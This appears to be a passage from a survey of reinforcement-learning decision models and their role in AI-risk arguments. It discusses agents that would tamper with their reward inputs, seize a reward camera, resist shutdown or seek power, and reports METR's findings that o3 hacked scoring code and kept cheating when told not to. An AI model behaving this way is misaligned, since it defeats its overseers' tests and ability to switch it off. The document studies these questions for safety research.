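If w drifts upward from 0.5, rising by 0.001 each time a good machine runs, wear becomes certain after 500 runs. The workshop should stop repairing after about 390 runs. A learner that weights every observation equally, as step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, would estimate w at only 0.69 by then and keep repairing until about run 1,125. The shrinking step sizes that guarantee convergence in a stationary process cause this delay.

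The usual remedy is a constant step size, which makes the learner forget old data. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate lags behind the truth by only about 0.01 on average, but it never stops fluctuating. When the true chance is 0.75, eight periods of wear in a row can push an accurate estimate above 0.89, and this usually happens within a few dozen runs. The learner then stops repairing too early and never sees a good machine again, so it has no data that could correct the mistake. To avoid this, a learner in a changing world has to keep exploring indefinitely, here by making some repairs as experiments even when repair looks like the worse choice.

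A designer could instead make the process stationary again by adding the number of runs to the state, but a single machine reaches each count only once, so no state would recur. Rust could use mileage as a state because he had records on 104 buses, many of which passed the same mileage.

Other learners are a harder source of change to handle because they respond to what the agent does. Suppose the smuggler in the two-coves game concludes from last month's records that the patrol favours the north cove. If the patrol is learning too, those records describe a strategy it has since changed. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this kind of learning retrospective and argue that agents among other learners should instead predict how the others will change.

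In principle, an agent can do this without assuming stationarity. It starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, which may include how the environment will change, and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule. If the true hypothesis has positive probability at the start, the predictions converge to the truth. Economists call this condition a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet in games, because a player's list of hypotheses has to include the best responses to the hypotheses on it. If the smuggler adds the patrol's strategy to its list, the smuggler's best plan may change. The patrol must then add the new plan to its own list, which may change the patrol's strategy to one that the smuggler hasn't considered, and so on.

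### Worlds too big to finish learning

Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that never changes, so a learner that finds it can stop learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the expectation that learning ends this way one of the field's dogmas, along with the reward hypothesis. They prefer to treat learning as endless adaptation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports the change but notes that the proposal ignores the long history of evolutionary algorithms, which could give "adaptation" more substance.

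In 2023 Abel and other colleagues had defined a problem as *continual reinforcement learning* if the best agents never stop learning. Which agents are best depends on which are available, and so on how large an agent can be.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. A small agent may have to keep learning even if the world's rules are fixed. Suppose the workshop's owner moves a controller between two sites, leaving it at each for months at a time, and the chance of wear is 0.2 at one site and 0.8 at the other. A controller that can store two numbers and recognize the site can learn both probabilities and then stop learning. If a controller can store only one number and must stop learning, its best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.3 at both sites. If it instead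 relearns the number after each move, it is nearly right most of the time.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out Javed and Sutton's argument that faster computers won't solve this, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. More computing power also lets people sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to model.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) shows that, for a decision-maker with limited memory, the outcome depends on whether cognitive resources grow faster than the complexity of the environment. If they do, the smallest achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise it does not, and under one further assumption performance eventually gets worse even though total resources keep growing. So Javed and Sutton are making an empirical bet about relative growth, which could turn out differently in different fields. In Go, for example, computers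 improved while the rules became no more complicated.

Researchers studying continual learning usually limit the agent's memory or computing power by hand. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked for a setting where the limit comes from the agent's place in the world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent. The agent occupies a finite patch of cells, so it is always smaller than the grid.

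They then gave such an agent something to maximize, which they call *interactivity*. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent that keeps reciting the same 1,000 random digits can score about 1,000 digits' worth, but it needs enough memory to store them. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity.

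No program can compute K in general, so they replaced it with prediction errors. The agent's score is the error it would have made with its predictor frozen, minus the error it makes while the predictor keeps learning. They proved that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal on this measure. That meets a condition from *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), which asked for test environments in which the best agent of any finite size never stops learning and extra capacity never brings diminishing returns.

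The proof is less surprising than it sounds, because the objective already requires the agent to keep learning. If the predictor stops changing, the two errors are identical and the score is zero. An agent rewarded for the workshop's profits might still learn all it needs and stop.

Their experiment is also far from a big world, because the agent observed only its own actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity and did better with more layers, while interactivity collapsed in networks with the usual nonlinear units. This is some evidence, from a task with no outside world, that common networks are poor at continual learning.

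### An agent outside its world

In an MDP, the policy π and the transition probabilities p are separate functions, and the probability of a history is their product:

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = P(s₀) π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) …

An action affects only the next state. It can't alter the agent's policy, the memory and computation that produce the policy, or the function r that assigns rewards, unless the modeller has included these in the state. Planners could safely accept this assumption because the systems they managed couldn't alter the planning process. For example, customers who received a Sears catalogue couldn't change the computer on which Howard had worked out the mailing policy.

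Sutton and Barto keep this separation for learning agents by treating the boundary as the limit of the agent's control, not the limit of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated and still face a difficult task, just as someone may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. But drawing the boundary on a diagram doesn't prevent the agent from changing its reward, so the designer has to make sure that it can't.

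In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto point out that an animal's brain produces its reward signals, so on this rule part of the brain belongs to the environment. They also separate reward from evolutionary fitness. The reward function that makes a limited learner fittest may differ from fitness, for example because it encourages behaviour that improves fitness only later. Evolution takes the place of the designer, and the "agent" is only the part of the animal that learns and chooses.

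The separation can fail when the controller is a physical device. Suppose the workshop's controller always repairs a worn machine and shares its power supply. Each time a good machine runs, there is a 5 per cent chance of a surge that resets the controller to its factory setting, which is never to repair. In the ordinary model, which cannot represent an event that changes the policy, a good machine is worth 62.8. With the surges included, it is worth 59.6. A surge protector would therefore be worth up to 3.2, but in the ordinary model it is worth nothing.

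The remedy is again to add to the state, this time the controller's own condition, "intact" or "reset". The arithmetic then works, but the model no longer describes an agent that chooses at every step, because a reset controller has no choice left to make. If surges can also corrupt its memory or its learning rule, those belong in the state too. Under a strict reading of the boundary rule, anything the world can alter lies outside the agent. The world can alter every part of a physical machine, so no part of the machine would count as the agent.

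Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring accepted this conclusion in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their formulation, the environment runs the agent's program and may rewrite it at any step. The only remaining choice is the initial program, which the designers pick subject to a limit on its length. The decision therefore returns to someone like Howard's analyst, who must now predict everything the world might do to the program. The formulation defines this problem exactly but provides no practical method for solving it.

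*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a further difficulty, the agent's size relative to its environment. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from the world and interact with it only through fixed channels. MIRI (2018), the research institute where both worked, explains that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. An agent inside the environment has no room for such a model, which would have to include the agent and the model itself.

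### Copies of the same agent

Taking the maximum in the Bellman equation means comparing actions while holding everything else about the present fixed. This is reasonable for an agent outside the world, but it is open to question when the world contains other agents that reason in the same way.

Meulemans and colleagues use the case of two identical copies of an AI agent that play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. If the copy's choice is held fixed, defecting always pays more, by 5 to 3 or by 1 to 0. But suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that its copy will choose as it does. Then

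Cooperate: 3q

Defect: q + 5(1 − q)

Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Meulemans and colleagues reach this result by dropping the agent's assumption that it is separate from its environment. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes that contain it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. They see language models as a rough practical counterpart, since one network can predict both its own words and the replies to them.

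Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is rational. Causal decision theorists say the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause its copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Their theorems show how agents that reason this way would behave, but don't settle which theory is right.

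The agents also need a grain of truth, now about universes that contain the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists and can reason consistently about agents that use the same predictor. But it starts from all computable universes, so no one could run it, and it serves only as an ideal to compare real systems with.

### No standard model of an agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* traces part of the difficulty to the field's habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents. Researchers have a standard model of the environment in the MDP and its variants, but no equivalent for the agent. Abel and colleagues argue that Q-learning doesn't fill the gap because it is one procedure an agent might follow, whereas an MDP describes a whole family of problems. Without a standard model of the agent, it is hard even to ask in general terms where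 an agent ends or how its limited resources affect it.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and a larger group argue that there may be no single answer, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference. That frame includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and what the observer counts as a goal. In the workshop, one observer might treat the controller as the agent and the manager who cancels repairs as part of its environment. Another might treat controller and manager together as one agent that maintains machines. Both observers can write down a correct MDP, but "the best policy" means something different in each, because cancelling a repair is one of the agent's decisions only in the second.

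### When the idealization is good enough

Control engineers answer these objections by pointing out that they work with models, and a model can't be faulted merely for leaving things out. Kalman and his co-authors wrote in 1969, in a passage Klein quotes, that control theory "does not deal with the real world, but only with mathematical models" of parts of it. Powell likewise repeats the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

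The answer is sound as long as the omissions don't change the decision by much, and there is some way to check each assumption. A modeller can test a state by checking whether older history helps predict the model's errors. If it does, the state is missing something, but if it doesn't, there may be too little data to tell, as with Powell's health official. For stationarity, the modeller can compare how fast the process changes with how fast the learner forgets. A learner with a step size of 0.1 relies mainly on its last ten or twenty observations, and over that time the workshop's chance of wear moves by only 0.01 or 0.02. The same learner could not keep up if the chance of wear changed completely every five runs.

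Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent inside a larger computation is equivalent to an ordinary agent facing a POMDP if everything that can affect its internal state arrives through its inputs. The usual model can therefore still hold for an agent that is part of the world. The workshop's controller breaks this condition because a surge can reach its memory without passing through its inputs, and a surge protector would restore the condition.

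Programs that play backgammon and Go are almost perfectly separate from their environments, since no legal move can alter the computer that chose it. A coding agent acts by running commands on a computer, which may also hold the agent's instructions, its notes or the tests that score its work. The agent then stays separate from its environment only as long as someone else prevents it from editing those files.

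## How the formalism entered arguments about AI risk

An agent that can edit the tests that score its work can raise its reward without doing the work. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have used decision processes to ask whether a very capable agent would do this or resist shutdown. The answers depend on where the reward comes from, how far ahead the agent looks and how close its policy is to optimal.

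### AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter tried to define the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, which he called AIXI. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies the probabilities when they are unknown. A companion paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, cites Bellman's 1957 book.

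AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It rules out every program that disagrees with its history so far, and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. At step k it chooses

a(k) = arg max<sub>a(k)</sub> Σ<sub>x(k)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>x(m)</sub> [ r(k) + … + r(m) ] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

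Here x(k) is the observation and reward at step k, and m is the agent's last step. The final sum covers the programs that would produce the whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The alternating maxima and sums are backward induction, with the complete history in place of a state.

Suppose two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If the shorter predicts a total reward of 1 from pressing a button and the longer predicts 6, the expected total reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.

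In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, because a computer could approach AIXI's choices only in the limit. Hutter also designed a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but even a 100-bit limit leaves over 10³⁰ programs. Some safety researchers object that AIXI is a brute-force search that resembles intelligence only when computation is unlimited.

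AIXI's reward arrives from outside as an input, and its designer must choose m. The definition says nothing about what the reward measures.

### The delusion box

According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau formalized a related idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own inputs with any others. They also placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could alter it.

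For the workshop's controller at γ = 0.9, the best honest policy is worth 62.8 when the machine is good. Setting its own reward input to 10 in every period would be worth 100. The controller's reward would then no longer depend on the machine, but the controller would still have to keep running. A 5 per cent chance each period that someone erases its code would reduce the 100 to 69. Ring and Orseau likewise found that, under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, because it learns nothing from invented inputs.

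This conclusion assumes that reward is a number the agent receives. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent instead apply the function r(s, a) to its own model of the world. A controller that values a good machine then gains nothing from a false reading if its model records that the reading is false. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

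An agent might also rewrite its reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter suggest that an agent should judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose the controller considers rewriting its function to give a reward of 10 per period for doing nothing. The current function would still give at most 4 per period for the neglected machine, so the controller would judge this plan worse than repairing.

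### Why an agent might take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, do not need unlimited computation. They imagine a box whose screen shows how well the world is going, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is the number on the screen, or its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The argument then needs six premises:

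1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap. For example, the agent can hold a card marked "1" in front of the camera.
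5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, lasting control of the reward is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it, if winning is possible.

Given the first four premises, the agent runs the test, receives a reward of 1 and learns that the camera hypothesis is right. The last two premises allow it to secure the camera permanently. It would then keep using energy to reduce any remaining risk of losing control. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the danger as competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

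The agent's horizon matters a great deal here. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card earns 1 in every step from now on. If it is wrong, the test wastes one step and earns nothing. With probability p for the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile if

0.4p / (1 − γ) > 0.6 (1 − p)

At γ = 0.99 the agent should run the test if p is above about 1.5 per cent, but at γ = 0 only if p is above 60 per cent. A long horizon therefore makes the third premise easier to satisfy, since only a very strong bias would stop the agent from running the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or giving the agent a short horizon, as one remedy, though with reservations. Other remedies include imitating people and making the agent averse to risk.

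The fifth premise fails for a chess program, which can only make legal moves. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that internet access would give an agent many more options. The second premise is a bigger assumption than it seems, because it takes for granted that the trained system plans to obtain reward at all.

### Hiding the reward from the machine

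In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell criticizes what he calls the *standard model*, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. The model extends well beyond reinforcement learning. Control engineers minimize a cost, operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards, and statisticians minimize a loss. Russell objects that people rarely manage to write down everything they want. He argues that a capable machine with a flawed objective would pursue it anyway, and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

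In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed an alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). It is a version of Shapley's stochastic games in which the two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them by watching the human. To the robot, the true reward function is a hidden part of the state, so its problem is a POMDP. CIRL still uses the planners' mathematics, but without their assumption that the decision-maker knows the objective.

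*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. In the notation of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max { E[U], 0 }

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10:

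| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 60 per cent sure should wait even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. At 95 per cent it should wait for a perfect human but override a fallible one. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain, which is a problem for a machine designed to learn what people want.

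*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the human different information, and finds that the robot should then sometimes avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if programmers make mistakes in the set of possible reward functions, the robot can also become wrongly certain about the reward and lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Designers no longer have to write down the right reward function, but they do have to include it among the possibilities and correctly describe how people with that reward function behave.

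### Most rewards favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies have in common across many possible rewards.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. Once it shuts down or enters a room, it stays there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from one continuous distribution. If γ is near 1, only the reward of the final state matters, so the robot should go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4.

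If γ is near 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards of shutdown and the corridor, and the probability of avoiding shutdown is about 1/2. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability at any γ is 1/2 + γ/4.

With a long horizon, the result holds even if rewards aren't random. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest number in only six of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They compare a reward function with all the versions made by reshuffling its rewards among the states, a set they call its *orbit*.

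Their general theorem covers an agent that maximizes average reward. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, such as "stay in one of the rooms" and "stay shut down". Its symmetry condition requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger. The two sets must also share no states with any other outcome that could be best. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among states make the larger set optimal as make the smaller one optimal.

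The proof pairs each case where shutdown has the highest reward with its own counterpart, in which shutdown and the first room swap rewards and that room is best. For agents that discount future rewards, the copy has to match at every step, and few environments meet this condition. The corridor example does not, since nothing on the shutdown side corresponds to the corridor.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

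POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the best attainable value for a given reward function, R(s) is the reward of the present state, and the average is over reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3.

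In many environments, shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents with long horizons would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

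### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem is about optimal policies in finite, fully observed MDPs. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. In a footnote to a later version, they add that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes true. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces the footnote.

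Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* dropped the assumptions that the agent acts optimally and observes the full state of its environment. It instead requires the decision procedure to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing the rewards or some other setting can redirect it. Suppose the robot always picks the second-best end state. Shutdown is second best in 6 of the 24 assignments, so the robot still avoids it in 18. A robot that chooses an end state at random also avoids shutdown three-quarters of the time. The tendency thus comes from the number of alternatives to shutdown rather than the robot's intelligence, though a more capable robot could do more to resist being switched off.

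In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that a system learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Training determines how that goal values familiar states but not new ones, so they apply the counting argument to the new states and prove that the system is likely to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. If the corridor robot had never met any of its four end states in training, the answer would still be 3/4. The argument still needs separate evidence that training produces a goal of this kind.

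Turner has become less comfortable with the approach. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he called objective maximization an unnatural frame for the properties people want from a powerful AI system. He later wrote that both papers mistakenly treated reward as a trained system's target, the first strongly and the second less so. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he worries instead about people who turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, and about misuse by states. He sees no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without anyone prompting them to do a large-scale task.

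### What the counting arguments leave out

Philosophers have questioned whether these theorems support predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

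Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires about both how the world turns out and how it gets there. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it varies less than the value of a guaranteed outcome and is less often the highest.

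When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping its desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The corridor robot has the second bias, so he and Turner largely agree on such cases. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. If an agent is highly disruptive, for example, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

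In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) stresses that the theorems show only that most rewards favour keeping options open. The risk argument needs the much stronger conclusion that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He makes a similar complaint about a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from any region of the universe that it doesn't care about. The designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and the theorems give no reason to expect them to make it care little.

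Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose the robot's designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 100 harmless states that the robot can move between but never leave. With independent rewards and γ near 1, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 100/103, or about 97 per cent. If the argument still holds, designers can easily make most agents harmless by adding such states. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as equivalent to shutdown, counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

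A defender could reply that a simulation's designers can add as many states as they like, but cannot decide which outcomes a trained system's goals will depend on. This is a reasonable answer to the trick of adding states, but a defender who gives it concedes that a prediction needs information about the system's goals.

Reshuffling rewards also takes no account of the designers' intentions. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling the correct moral values of these actions would rank something above helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The remaining dispute is about how well designers can shape a system's goals, which the theorems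 do not address.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it can predict, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Risk arguments without a decision process

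Some of the best-known arguments never used this formalism. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced system with almost any goals would try to survive, preserve those goals, improve itself and acquire resources. He relied on expected utility theory, which requires preferences over outcomes but no states, transitions or discount factor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version assumes only final goals and means of achieving them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case without an MDP, starting from reasons to expect goal-directed systems, including their economic value.

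| Argument | Reward | Horizon | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | An input from outside | A fixed lifetime | Exact, with unlimited computation |
| Delusion box | An input the agent can replace | Long | Exact |
| Taking over the reward | An input whose source the agent must infer | Long enough to repay a test | Rational planning, not perfection |
| Off-switch game | The human's utility, hidden from the robot | One decision | Exact for the robot, while the human may err |
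| Avoiding shutdown | One number per state, reshuffled | Average reward, or γ near 1 | Exact at first, later any retargetable procedure |
| Omohundro's drives | Utility of outcomes | Not specified | Rational choice |

Objections to Markov states or scalar rewards at each step don't affect Omohundro's argument, but it still depends on treating an AI system as a maximizer. It also doesn't specify a planning horizon, so it can't show whether a system that looks only a few steps ahead would acquire resources that become useful later.

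## Whether trained systems pursue reward

Theorems about optimal policies describe the behaviour that would maximize reward, but arguments about risk depend on what a trained system will actually do. Some researchers expect training to produce systems that aim at reward itself. Others think that reward only strengthens the behaviour that led to it, so a trained system may never represent reward or aim at it.

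### What reward does during training

Turner defended the second view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In their simplest form, each action changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return, and α is the step size. The return determines how far the weights move and in which direction, but it is not an input to the policy. A controller can therefore learn to repair worn machines without representing reward.

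Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened plans to get the button pressed. The robot even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then put less rubbish in the bin.

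The usual argument that trained systems pursue reward is that training selects policies with high reward, so it should end with policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Turner also denies that convergence theorems support this argument, because they require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

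Whether a trained system pursues reward may depend on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. MuZero, for example, chooses moves by searching through its own predictions of reward, so reward plays a part in its decisions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a better version of the selection argument. Modern language models train on many different tasks, each with a *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. Working out what the grader scores highly helps with nearly all of these tasks, while a preference for red objects helps with very few. Turner had noted that varied training might reinforce reasoning about reward in many ways at once, and he had not analysed training that starts from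 a language model. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders from its training text, so training may be able to reinforce reasoning about them from the start.

### How to tell the possibilities apart

Suppose a meter measures the output of the workshop's machine and supplies the controller's reward, and a lamp lights when the machine is worn. Three controllers might behave identically in training, always repairing a worn machine. They differ only when the reward and its usual signs come apart:

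| Test | Pursues reward | Pursues a correlate of reward (a good machine) | Has a habit (repairs when the lamp lights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp fails, but other sensors show wear | Repairs | Repairs | Keeps running |
| The lamp lights, but the controller can set the meter to its maximum instead of repairing | Sets the meter | Repairs | Repairs |

The second test is close to Turner's definition of a *reward optimizer*, a system that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. Højmark and colleagues use a weaker definition, calling a system reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A system could meet only the weaker definition, which explains some of the disagreement about what the evidence shows.

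### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early experiment. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

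Agents sometimes collected the moved coin, but probably by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found, however, that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

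More varied training solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

These agents were either pursuing a correlate of reward or following a habit. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because an agent that aims for the wall and one that has learned to keep moving right behave alike. It is good evidence that high reward in training does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. It is weaker evidence about current language models, because a small game-playing network has no concept of a grader that training could reinforce.

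### Language models that cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, describes it in several models on programming and research tasks, mainly in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program, but the program it wrote interfered with the timing and looked up the answer that the scoring software had already calculated.

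o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where it could see the whole scoring function, it cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task in every run. It could recognize what it had done. After one such plan, the testers asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task. o3 cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, 95 per cent when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70 per cent when the prompt presented the work as helping research on Alzheimer's disease. Each prompt was run 20 times, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two runs. The figures show that cheating persisted, but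 not which instruction worked best.

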